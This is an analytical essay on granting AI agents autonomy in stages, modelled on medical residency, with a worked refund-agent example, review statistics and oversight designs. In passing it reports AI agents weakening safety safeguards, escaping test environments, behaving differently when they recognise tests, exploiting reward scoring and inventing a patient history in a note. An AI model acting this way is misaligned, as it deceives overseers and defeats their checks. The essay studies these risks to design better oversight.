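Anthropic interprets the gradual change as "a steady accumulation of trust", in which new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions doesn't prove that experienced users watch more closely. Someone who approves every action can object at the prompt, so they have little need to interrupt. Once they turn the prompts off, they may raise the same objections by interrupting. The gradual change itself may not reflect growing trust, because people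 who distrusted the agent may have given up long before their 750th session, and some of those who stayed may just have found the setting they wanted all along.

Users seem to approve many of an agent's permission requests out of habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is not a problem in itself, but the difference suggests that people read plans and approve permission requests without reading them. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

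Users' growing reliance on the agent therefore looks like a mixture of earned trust and habit, and these data can't separate the two. Full automatic approval is also much cruder than entrustment in residency, because it covers everything the agent does in a session, from renaming a file to deleting a database, and users can turn it on without any record of how well the agent has done either task.

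### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop receives 5,000 refund requests a month and wants an agent to handle them. The shop should first define the task as narrowly as a residency program defines an EPA. The task starts when a customer asks for a refund and ends when the agent has paid or refused it and recorded the reason. It covers orders of up to $100 from the past 60 days and excludes gift cards, disputed card payments and any customer under investigation for fraud.

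The shop also has to define a serious error, which here means paying someone who is not entitled to a refund, paying the wrong account, or refusing someone who is entitled. If the shop counted only wrong payments, an agent that refused everyone would have a perfect record. The shop can't rely on complaints instead of reviewing the agent's decisions, because a customer who wrongly receives $80 has no reason to complain.

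| Stage | What the agent does | What people check | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Recommends paying or refusing | Every decision, before it takes effect | No serious error in 300 decisions |
| Escalation | Decides alone unless a trigger applies | Escalated cases within the hour, all others the next day | At most three serious errors in the next 3,000 decisions |
| Sampling | Decides alone, with the same triggers | Escalated cases, and 250 random decisions a month | None |

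A person also approves each promotion. The numbers come from the formula for a run of error-free cases. If reviewers find no serious error in 300 decisions, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 50 errors a month. At that rate, the $100 limit would keep wrong payments to at most $5,000 a month, and staff would see each error the next day. Some of the money would be gone by then, but staff could still refund a customer the agent had wrongly refused.

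The shop needs stronger evidence before it stops checking every decision. Requiring 3,000 decisions without a serious error would put the upper limit on the serious error rate at 0.1%, but a very good agent that makes one such error in 2,000 decisions would fail that test 78% of the time. If the shop allows three errors, the same agent passes 93% of the time, but the upper limit rises to about 0.26%, or 13 errors a month. The Cloud Security Alliance lists refunds within limits as suitable work for a senior agent, but its requirement of more than 95% accuracy would allow nearly 250 wrong decisions a month in this shop.

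The escalation triggers could include:

- an amount over $100, or a third refund to the same customer in 90 days
- a request to pay a different card or account
- delivery records that contradict the customer's account
- any mention of injury or legal action
- a message that tries to give the agent instructions
- a customer who asks for a person

The payment system can check the amount, the account and the number of earlier refunds by itself, so those triggers work even if the agent misses the problem. Amazon Web Services' design guide *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* recommends enforcing permissions outside the agent for this reason.

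Too many triggers would make human review less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as limited, so each routine case sent to a person leaves less attention for a dangerous one. If the triggers caught 20% of requests, staff would have to handle 1,000 cases a month and would probably start to skim them.

If the agent's error rate rose to 1% in the sampling stage, a month's sample of 250 would have a 92% chance of including at least one error, according to the formula for sampled review. But the sample would include, on average, only two or three of the month's 50 errors.

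### When the agent loses autonomy

The shop could use two rules for lowering the agent's autonomy. If the agent pays an account that doesn't belong to the customer, or gets around the $100 limit, it immediately needs approval for every decision again. If the monthly sample contains two or more serious errors of any other kind, staff go back to checking every decision the next day.

If the reviewers notice every error, an agent with a true error rate of 2% would lose its autonomy in 96% of months, and one with a rate of 0.2% would lose it in 9%. The shop would therefore needlessly demote a good agent about once a year. This is acceptable because an agent won't appeal and the only drawback is a few weeks of extra checking.

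A demoted agent has to meet the original condition again before it returns to sampling. Otherwise it could move up and down every month on luck alone. AWS addresses this by setting the promotion score five points higher than the demotion score. It also keeps safety separate from the overall score, so speed and accuracy can't compensate for a dangerous action. But its template scores agents over a window of only 50 actions. Fifty actions without a serious error are still consistent with an error rate of about 6%, which is far too high for the "full access" its top tier allows.

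### What a model update does to the record

Now suppose the agent has made 2,850 decisions without a serious error when its supplier replaces the underlying AI model. The new version makes another 150, also without one. If the shop counts all 3,000 decisions together, they suggest an error rate below 0.1%. But the old version made most of them, and the new version's 150 are too few to rule out an error rate as high as 2%.

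Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body should certify an agent's maximum level of autonomy. Under their proposal, a change to the model, instructions, tools or setting can invalidate the certificate, though the developer could renew it faster after a minor change. A new tool can matter as much as a new model. For example, an agent that could previously only issue refunds poses a different risk if it can also edit customers' bank details.

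The shop needs 3,300 decisions to bring an agent to the sampling stage, which takes about 20 days at 5,000 requests a month. If the supplier updated the model every month and the agent started again from nothing each time, it would spend two-thirds of its time under full review.

It is cheaper to test the new version on old requests with known answers, with payments switched off. AWS recommends such a test after every change to an agent's instructions, configuration or tools. The test should include deliberate attempts to trick the agent, and a single unauthorized action should block the release. If the new version made no serious errors on 1,000 old requests, the upper limit on its serious error rate would be 0.3% for similar requests. Old requests can't show how it would handle new kinds of fraud, or what customers would write in reply to its questions. The shop should therefore still check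 every decision for a while after the test, but it could reasonably skip the approval stage after a small update.

### When reviewers stop looking

The rules so far assume that reviewers notice errors. A low correction rate can mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped checking. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness in their promotion rule. The Cloud Security Alliance's acceptance rate has the same weakness, because almost any agent would pass a 95% threshold if users approved 97% of requests out of habit.

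In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with an AI agent and approved or rejected its actions. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users would. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been people who already clicked fastest. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if real users caught three times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

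For the refund agent, a detection rate of 13.6% would make the record nearly useless. With 300 apparently error-free decisions, the upper limit on the true error rate would be about 7% instead of 1%. The demotion rule would also fail, because in a month when the agent made serious errors in 2% of decisions, the chance that reviewers found two or more in their sample would fall from 96% to 15%. During the approval stage, an agent whose reviewer clicks "approve" every time is in practice already acting alone, although nobody has decided to allow it.

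Better presentation may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervising a coding agent were confident but missed hidden defects. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of what might have gone wrong in that task.

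An agent's improvement can make its reviewer worse at catching errors. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. A reviewer who has seen 200 correct refund decisions in a row has a similar reason to expect the next one to be correct, although reading refund decisions differs from searching X-ray images.

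### Planting errors to test the reviewer

Airports address this with screening software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this shows screeners threats more often, gives them feedback they would otherwise seldom get, and measures how well each of them performs. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* adds that screeners whose monthly score falls below a standard must take remedial training.

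The same method works for agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the user catches them, and Weber and Taneja recommend periodic checks of this kind. The shop could mix 30 false recommendations with the 300 real ones in the approval stage. One might propose a refund for a parcel the customer never returned, and another might deny a refund to a customer who is clearly within the 60 days. The payment system has to block the planted cases, and the shop must leave them out of the agent's error count.

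If the reviewer catches 24 of the 30 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 80%, and the upper limit on the agent's error rate after 300 apparently error-free decisions rises from 1% to about 1.2%. With only 30 planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 92%, and at 61% the limit would be 1.6%. If the reviewer catches only four, the 300 decisions don't justify promotion, even if the agent is good.

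Planted errors are only useful if they are as hard to spot as real ones. Almost anyone would notice a $9,000 refund for a mug, so a test made of such cases would greatly overstate how many real errors the reviewer catches. The shop can copy errors the agent has made and change the details. Reviewers should know that the shop plants errors, but not which cases contain them, and the shop should tell them right away whether they caught one.

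Between tests, the shop can also watch for signs that reviewers aren't paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and review times that don't rise for more complex work. A reviewer who spends four seconds on every refund request, whether it is for a $5 phone case or three disputed items in one order, probably isn't reading the requests. The paper also suggests moving people between tasks before they tire.

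## Where AI agents differ from trainees

The refund agent gains autonomy much as a resident does, through a record of cases that people have reviewed. Mak Djulbegovic, a resident physician at Wills Eye Hospital, argues more generally that doctors trust trainees with real work only under supervision and with accountability, and that they should treat agents the same way. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* adds that competence depends on context, so an AI tool may be good enough for one job and unsafe for a similar one.

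The argument relies on several premises about whoever receives the autonomy:

1. Success on past cases predicts success on the next one.
2. The one who earned the promotion is the one who acts tomorrow.
3. Behavior stays the same when nobody is watching.
4. The trainee or agent asks for help when a case is too difficult.
5. The supervisor can tell good work from bad.
6. An error affects only the patients of the one who made it.
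7. Someone answers for the harm.
8. The risk to today's patients produces a skilled doctor for tomorrow's.

Residents satisfy some of these only in part, so an agent that falls short of one isn't necessarily worse than a resident.

### Whether a good record predicts the next case

A resident's record in one activity predicts performance fairly well in that activity but poorly in others, which is why programs that use EPAs entrust each activity separately. Attendings still assume residents have many skills that nobody has tested. For example, nobody tests whether a resident who can manage septic shock can count the tablets in a bottle, because people who can do the first can almost always do the second.

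AI models are less predictable than trainees. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

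Much of that drop may be arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated, it gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The drop still matters for agents, because their tasks have many steps. At 97% per step, an agent that can't correct its own mistakes would complete a 20-step task about 54% of the time.

The test overstates how often models fail at easy work, since the researchers started from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. But it does show where the models tend to fail. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. Utah's renewal system begins with a photograph of a pill bottle. Reading a label is a different task from counting mugs, but a good record with typed answers wouldn't justify trusting the system with photographs.

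Performance also varies between jobs that look similar to outsiders. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents speed up the company's research and where their performance remains uneven. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

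Residents also find some tasks harder than others, so these figures, if anything, support the residency method of granting autonomy one activity at a time. But an experienced attending can usually guess what a second-year resident will find hard, while a company has to measure this for an agent. The measurements also go out of date quickly. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's estimated success rate for agents rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, although the company cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

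### When the model changes

An agent may be running on a different model a month after it earns a permission, as in the refund example, whereas a resident is still the same person, perhaps a little out of practice.

A new version of a model can behave very differently from the previous one. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's general models further on simulated patients. In a blind comparison, board-certified physicians preferred the newly trained version in 87.6% of 97 cases. It was better on most measures but no better at avoiding under-triage (rating a patient's problem as less urgent than it is). An update that improves average performance can therefore leave one permitted activity no safer, or make it less safe.

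Switching to a cheaper model can be even riskier. Kelly and colleagues compared how often models got at least one answer right with how often they got all of them right. The gap was 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model and 80.1 for the least consistent.

A hospital can often avoid this problem by keeping one version of the model. That version doesn't tire on a night shift or lose a skill during a long rotation elsewhere, so in one respect the agent is more dependable than a resident. But the work around it can change. *From Agents to Governance* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that writes discharge summaries and becomes less accurate after the hospital changes its note template. An agent's permission therefore needs an expiry date even if the software stays the same.

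### Behavior when nobody is watching

Residents may behave better when someone is watching, which is why ten Cate and colleagues suggest spot checks.

Tests of AI models have a similar problem, because models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, describe this in models from 2026. Good test results are less convincing when a model can recognize the test, although recognition doesn't prove that the model behaves worse elsewhere. Suppose an agent makes serious errors in 5% of real cases. If it recognizes 80% of tests, makes no errors on those, and makes errors at its usual rate on the rest, its error rate in testing would be 1%. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference.

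Companies also can't assume that agents will leave their monitoring intact. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI, in an October 2026 incident report, described two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards against problematic AI behavior. A resident who skips an examination doesn't usually disable the hospital's incident reporting system as well.

An AI agent never has to work unobserved. An attending can't watch a resident at all hours, but software can record every action an agent takes. Reviewers can also check a sample of real cases after the agent has finished them, and these cases contain no artificial details that would reveal a test. This supervision is stricter than any residency program could impose, though it doesn't rule out different behavior in rare situations that the sample misses.

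### Asking for help

Residents sometimes call for help too late or not at all, partly because they worry about their credibility. An agent has no reputation to protect, and its developer can set it to escalate more readily. In Utah's pilot, the reviewing doctor judged about a third of the system's escalations unnecessary, but few attendings would complain if a new resident was this cautious.

An agent, like a resident, has to detect a problem before it can escalate it. Liévin and colleagues tested this in 200 simulated conversations with difficult patients, some of whom played down an emergency and resisted going to the hospital. The original model missed a warning sign in 45.5% of the conversations and failed to ask a critical question in 65.5%. For the trained version, the rates were 31.5% and 43.5%.

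Training made less difference to the final decision on urgency. The original model under-triaged eight of these patients (4.0%) and the trained model nine (4.5%). Both rates are fairly low, so the models often chose a safe level of urgency despite missing some information. But the test can't show how they would do with real patients, who may hide different things.

In one published case, a simulated patient had symptoms of a transient ischemic attack, a brief blockage of blood flow to the brain. The original model correctly advised emergency care but ended the conversation early, then filled in the clinical note with a medical history it had never collected. An attending who caught a resident doing this would no longer trust any of that resident's notes.

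Many proposals for agents rely on a confidence threshold. Cao and colleagues, for instance, want clinicians to step in when an agent's confidence falls below a set level. This works only if the agent is well calibrated, meaning it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Suppose an agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and escalates the 100 cases with the lowest confidence. If low confidence is a good sign of error, those 100 might include 40 of the errors. If confidence is unrelated to error, they will include about five, and about 45 will reach patients. A company can test the threshold before deployment by checking how many known errors fall below it.

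### Judging work that the supervisor could not do

An attending has usually done the resident's job herself, although New York's inquiry heard that senior residents were sometimes more technically skilled. An AI agent's supervisor may be less capable than the agent. *The Humility Gap* (Fadul, 2026) cites a randomized trial in which doctors who used a language model did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources. The model alone scored higher than both groups. The trial measured diagnostic reasoning, not patients' health, but it gives good reason to doubt that putting a doctor in charge of a model always improves the result.

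Reviewers may also trust wrong answers. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, cite research in which patients and clinicians overrated confident, well-written AI answers. Attendings also tend to overrate residents who present well, but fluency is an even worse guide to a language model's accuracy because the model writes fluently whether it is right or wrong.

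In some fields a mechanical check can replace the senior's judgment. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-assisted proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody has to be a better mathematician than the AI to know the steps are valid. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means.

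Medicine allows this only in part. Software can check a prescription against a maximum dose, the patient's allergies and known drug interactions, and Zabolotnii and colleagues recommend building clinical AI around a core of such fixed rules. But no program can confirm that a patient with vague chest pain did not need a scan. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their training method, which scores consultations by indirect measures because the simulation cannot show how a real patient would have fared. For judgments like these, supervisors must either be able to do the work themselves or wait for patients' outcomes.

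### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose 100 residents each see 100 patients a year who take a particular pair of drugs, and each resident has a 2% chance of not knowing that the drugs interact. On average, two residents will not know, affecting 200 of the 10,000 patients. The chance that more than six will not know is less than 1%.

Now suppose one AI model treats all 10,000 patients and also has a 2% chance of this gap in its knowledge. The average number of affected patients is still 200, but there is a 98% chance that nobody is affected and a 2% chance that all 10,000 are. A hospital can limit the damage by giving a new model only a small share of patients at first, even if it did well in testing.

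A second AI model could check the first, but the two may share blind spots. If an agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and the checker misses a random 20% of them, four errors get through. But if half of the errors come from a blind spot that both models share, the checker misses those ten and two of the other ten, so 12 get through.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some indirect evidence on how alike models are. It gave eight models the same questions about their opinions ten times. A model's answers disagreed with each other 13% of the time on average and with other models' answers 22% of the time. The models were unanimous on 53 of the 119 positions examined. If errors followed the same pattern, a checker from another developer would be more independent than a second copy of the same model, but far from fully independent. This is only a hint, because the study measured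 opinions rather than errors.

The same problem affects tests in which AI fills every role. In *ResidencyRL*, one Gemini model wrote the cases, screened them for mistakes and graded the consultations. Another Gemini model played the patient and was also the starting point for the doctor agent. If these models are wrong about a drug in the same way, the agent could score full marks for a dangerous plan. Liévin and colleagues warn of "shared blind spots" and say that the method needs outside evidence.

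Like AI models, residents aren't fully independent of one another, because those who learned from the same attendings may have picked up the same bad habits. But a hospital's residents come from many medical schools, and its nurses and pharmacists trained separately. A pharmacist is therefore a more independent check on a resident's orders than most AI models are on each other's work.

### Who answers for the harm

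A resident who harms a patient through carelessness can lose a license and a career, though the attending remains ultimately responsible. Supervisors often pass residents who should fail, which weakens this threat, and residents who fear a bad evaluation may hide their doubts. The case for accountability therefore depends more on giving someone who can prevent harm a reason to do so than on frightening the trainee.

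An AI agent has no license to lose and no defined scope of practice. Fadul, a physician and company co-founder, objects to the phrase "physician supervision" partly for this reason. He thinks comparing an AI system with a resident may lead hospitals to build the wrong kind of oversight. He wants the people who design and monitor a system to be responsible for it, so that safety doesn't depend only on a doctor signing off on the result.

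That objection is sound when one doctor signs for a large volume of work. Zabolotnii and colleagues note that doctors who remain liable for AI-written text have to spend a lot of time checking it, even when it is good. A doctor who signs 300 drafts a day and spends two minutes on each needs ten hours. If she has only three, she will sign many drafts unread, and the hospital will be able to blame her for errors even though her signature has not made patients safer.

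The alternative is to hold institutions responsible. Cao and colleagues recommend that hospital policies explicitly divide accountability among supervising clinicians, the hospital and the developer. Courts may also impose this responsibility. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state, the company's agents had escaped testing environments. The state wants a court order requiring safeguards.

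Holding a developer liable could be more effective than holding a resident liable, because a developer can correct the fault in every copy of the system. This depends on the contract, since a developer that has disclaimed most of its liability has much less reason to act than a resident facing a licensing board.

### What the patients' risk pays for

Teaching hospitals accept some extra risk from residents because doing so helps produce the next generation of doctors. Grover, in *I became a good doctor by doing it badly first*, calls this the "service-education bargain", in which the hospital gets labor and the trainee gets an education. Complication rates differ widely between graduates of different obstetrics programs, which suggests that the education affects later patients.

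A deployed model usually doesn't learn from the cases it handles, so it is no more skilled after its thousandth prescription renewal than before its first. Supervised practice mainly provides evidence about how often the agent makes mistakes. That evidence is valuable, but each additional case adds less. After 3,000 cases without a serious error, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.10%. Another 300 such cases lower it only to 0.09%, whereas a resident could still learn a good deal from that many.

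A resident's need to learn is a good reason to let them place a central line under supervision, but it is a poor reason to let a fixed model treat patients, because the model does not learn from the cases it handles. A developer may use the reviewed cases to train its next version, so some of the risk to current patients could still improve later care. Patients may also benefit at once if they get a prescription renewal in an hour instead of a week. These are legitimate reasons to accept a small risk, but they have to justify it without the argument that the model needs practice.

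Agents could also take practice away from residents. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes a hypothetical resident planning treatment for a complex fracture near a joint. If an AI system immediately supplies the classification and recommends how to fix the bone, she may become good at verifying answers without learning to produce them. *Flight rules for clinical AI* calls the general danger "never skilling" and suggests restricting trainees' access to AI tools until they have basic clinical competence.

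The evidence for this concern is still limited, and the fracture case is hypothetical. An agent that took over paperwork could even give residents more time with patients, if the hospital did not fill that time with other work. But the concern matters for staged autonomy, which needs supervisors who can recognize a bad plan. Residents who never learn to make plans themselves will be poor judges of an agent's plans when they become attendings.

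### What agents make easier

Agents also have some advantages over residents when it comes to supervision, including the record they leave. Cao and colleagues recommend logging every instruction to an agent, every use of a software tool and every time a person overrules the agent. Unlike a resident's note, a log of software actions shows which records the agent opened and what it ordered, so a reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's own summary. The log can't show whether a patient's typed answers were true. Because of the incident at OpenAI, it should be stored where the agent can't change it.

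Another advantage of AI agents is that they can practice extensively without real patients. Residents train on simulators too, but never on the scale of *ResidencyRL*, for which Liévin and colleagues generated about 57,000 cases covering 81 conditions. A doctor who saw ten new patients every working day would need about 23 years to see that many. The agent interviewed each simulated patient by text, then submitted a diagnosis, a level of urgency, a treatment plan and a clinical note.

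The cases were designed so that an agent that reached a conclusion too quickly would do badly. In one, a 33-year-old woman with swollen lips would mention that she took "a blood pressure pill" but would name it only if the agent asked directly. The drug was lisinopril, which can cause this kind of swelling. In the published example, the agent asked for the name and told her that a clinician would see her shortly. It then submitted the right diagnosis, with a plan to stop the drug immediately and send her to the emergency department.

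The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earns a high score. A perfect consultation earned 3 points, while a single dangerous action, such as prescribing opioids to a patient who was hiding an addiction, lost 3. The agent also lost points if a conversation ran past 30 turns, because otherwise it tended to ask about every possible symptom. No residency program can set its trainees' incentives this precisely, but an agent will also exploit any mistake in the scoring.

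The trained agent reached a good diagnosis in 88.0% of the difficult simulated cases, compared with 81.0% for the original model. Results on outside tests are more informative because the grader in the main test favored the trained agent. Accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on exam-style cases and from 53.5% to 60.0% on cases from real hospital records. Neither improvement was statistically significant. The trained agent's much lower accuracy on the hospital cases than on the exam-style cases is a more important finding than either improvement.

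Simulation can therefore establish a very low error rate, but only for simulated patients. With 30,000 cases and no serious error, the upper limit on the serious error rate would be 1 in 10,000, far lower than any program could show for a resident. *ResidencyRL* used no real patients, covered only text conversations in English and never let the agent see test results or the effects of its treatment. Such training is a good reason to begin supervised work at a higher standard, but it can't replace that work.

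Hospitals can also undo some of what agents do. A pharmacy can cancel a renewal before the patient collects it, and an engineer can restore an earlier version of a model. In the discharge-summary example, the hospital goes back to the previous version when accuracy falls below 95%, but this might not work in the case as described, because the older version would have to read the same new template. Cao and colleagues also suggest a safer fallback of switching the agent off and returning to manual work, which requires staff who can still do the job. Some actions, like sending home a patient with an undiagnosed infection, can do harm that software can't reverse.

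A correction to an AI agent can reach every copy at once. When one resident learns from a mistake, other residents may still make it the following week. Pooling records from all the copies also makes rare mistakes easier to find. A mistake that occurs in one case in 500 has only an 18% chance of appearing in one resident's 100 cases, but it would appear about 20 times in 10,000 cases handled by copies of one agent. But the correction is also an update, so the company has to test that it hasn't caused a new problem elsewhere.

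### What carries over from residency

Most of the residency method survives these differences, but the parts that depend on a trainee's character or general competence need a substitute.

| Difference | What still works | What needs a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Ability is uneven | Separate permission for each activity | Tests of the easy steps, which supervisors of residents can take for granted |
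| The model can change | Permissions that expire | A fixed version, with new tests before any replacement acts |
| The model may recognize a test | Spot checks of real cases, chosen afterwards | Continuous monitoring that the agent can't alter, instead of trust in its integrity |
| The agent may not detect a problem | Written escalation triggers | Triggers that separate software applies, instead of reliance on humility |
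| The reviewer may know less than the agent | Review by people who can do the work themselves | Mechanical checks where they exist, and patients' outcomes where they don't |
| Copies share errors | A second check by someone with different training | A gradual rollout, and checks that don't rely on similar models |
| The agent has no career to lose | A named person with the time and authority to stop it | Liability for the hospital and the developer, instead of a license |
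| The model doesn't learn on the job | Supervised work as a source of evidence | Simulation for the agent's training, and protected practice for residents |

A hospital can arrange many of these substitutes itself, but it needs the developer's agreement to keep the agent on a fixed version, obtain complete logs and share liability. If the developer refuses, the hospital should continue to require approval before each consequential action, however good the agent's record looks.
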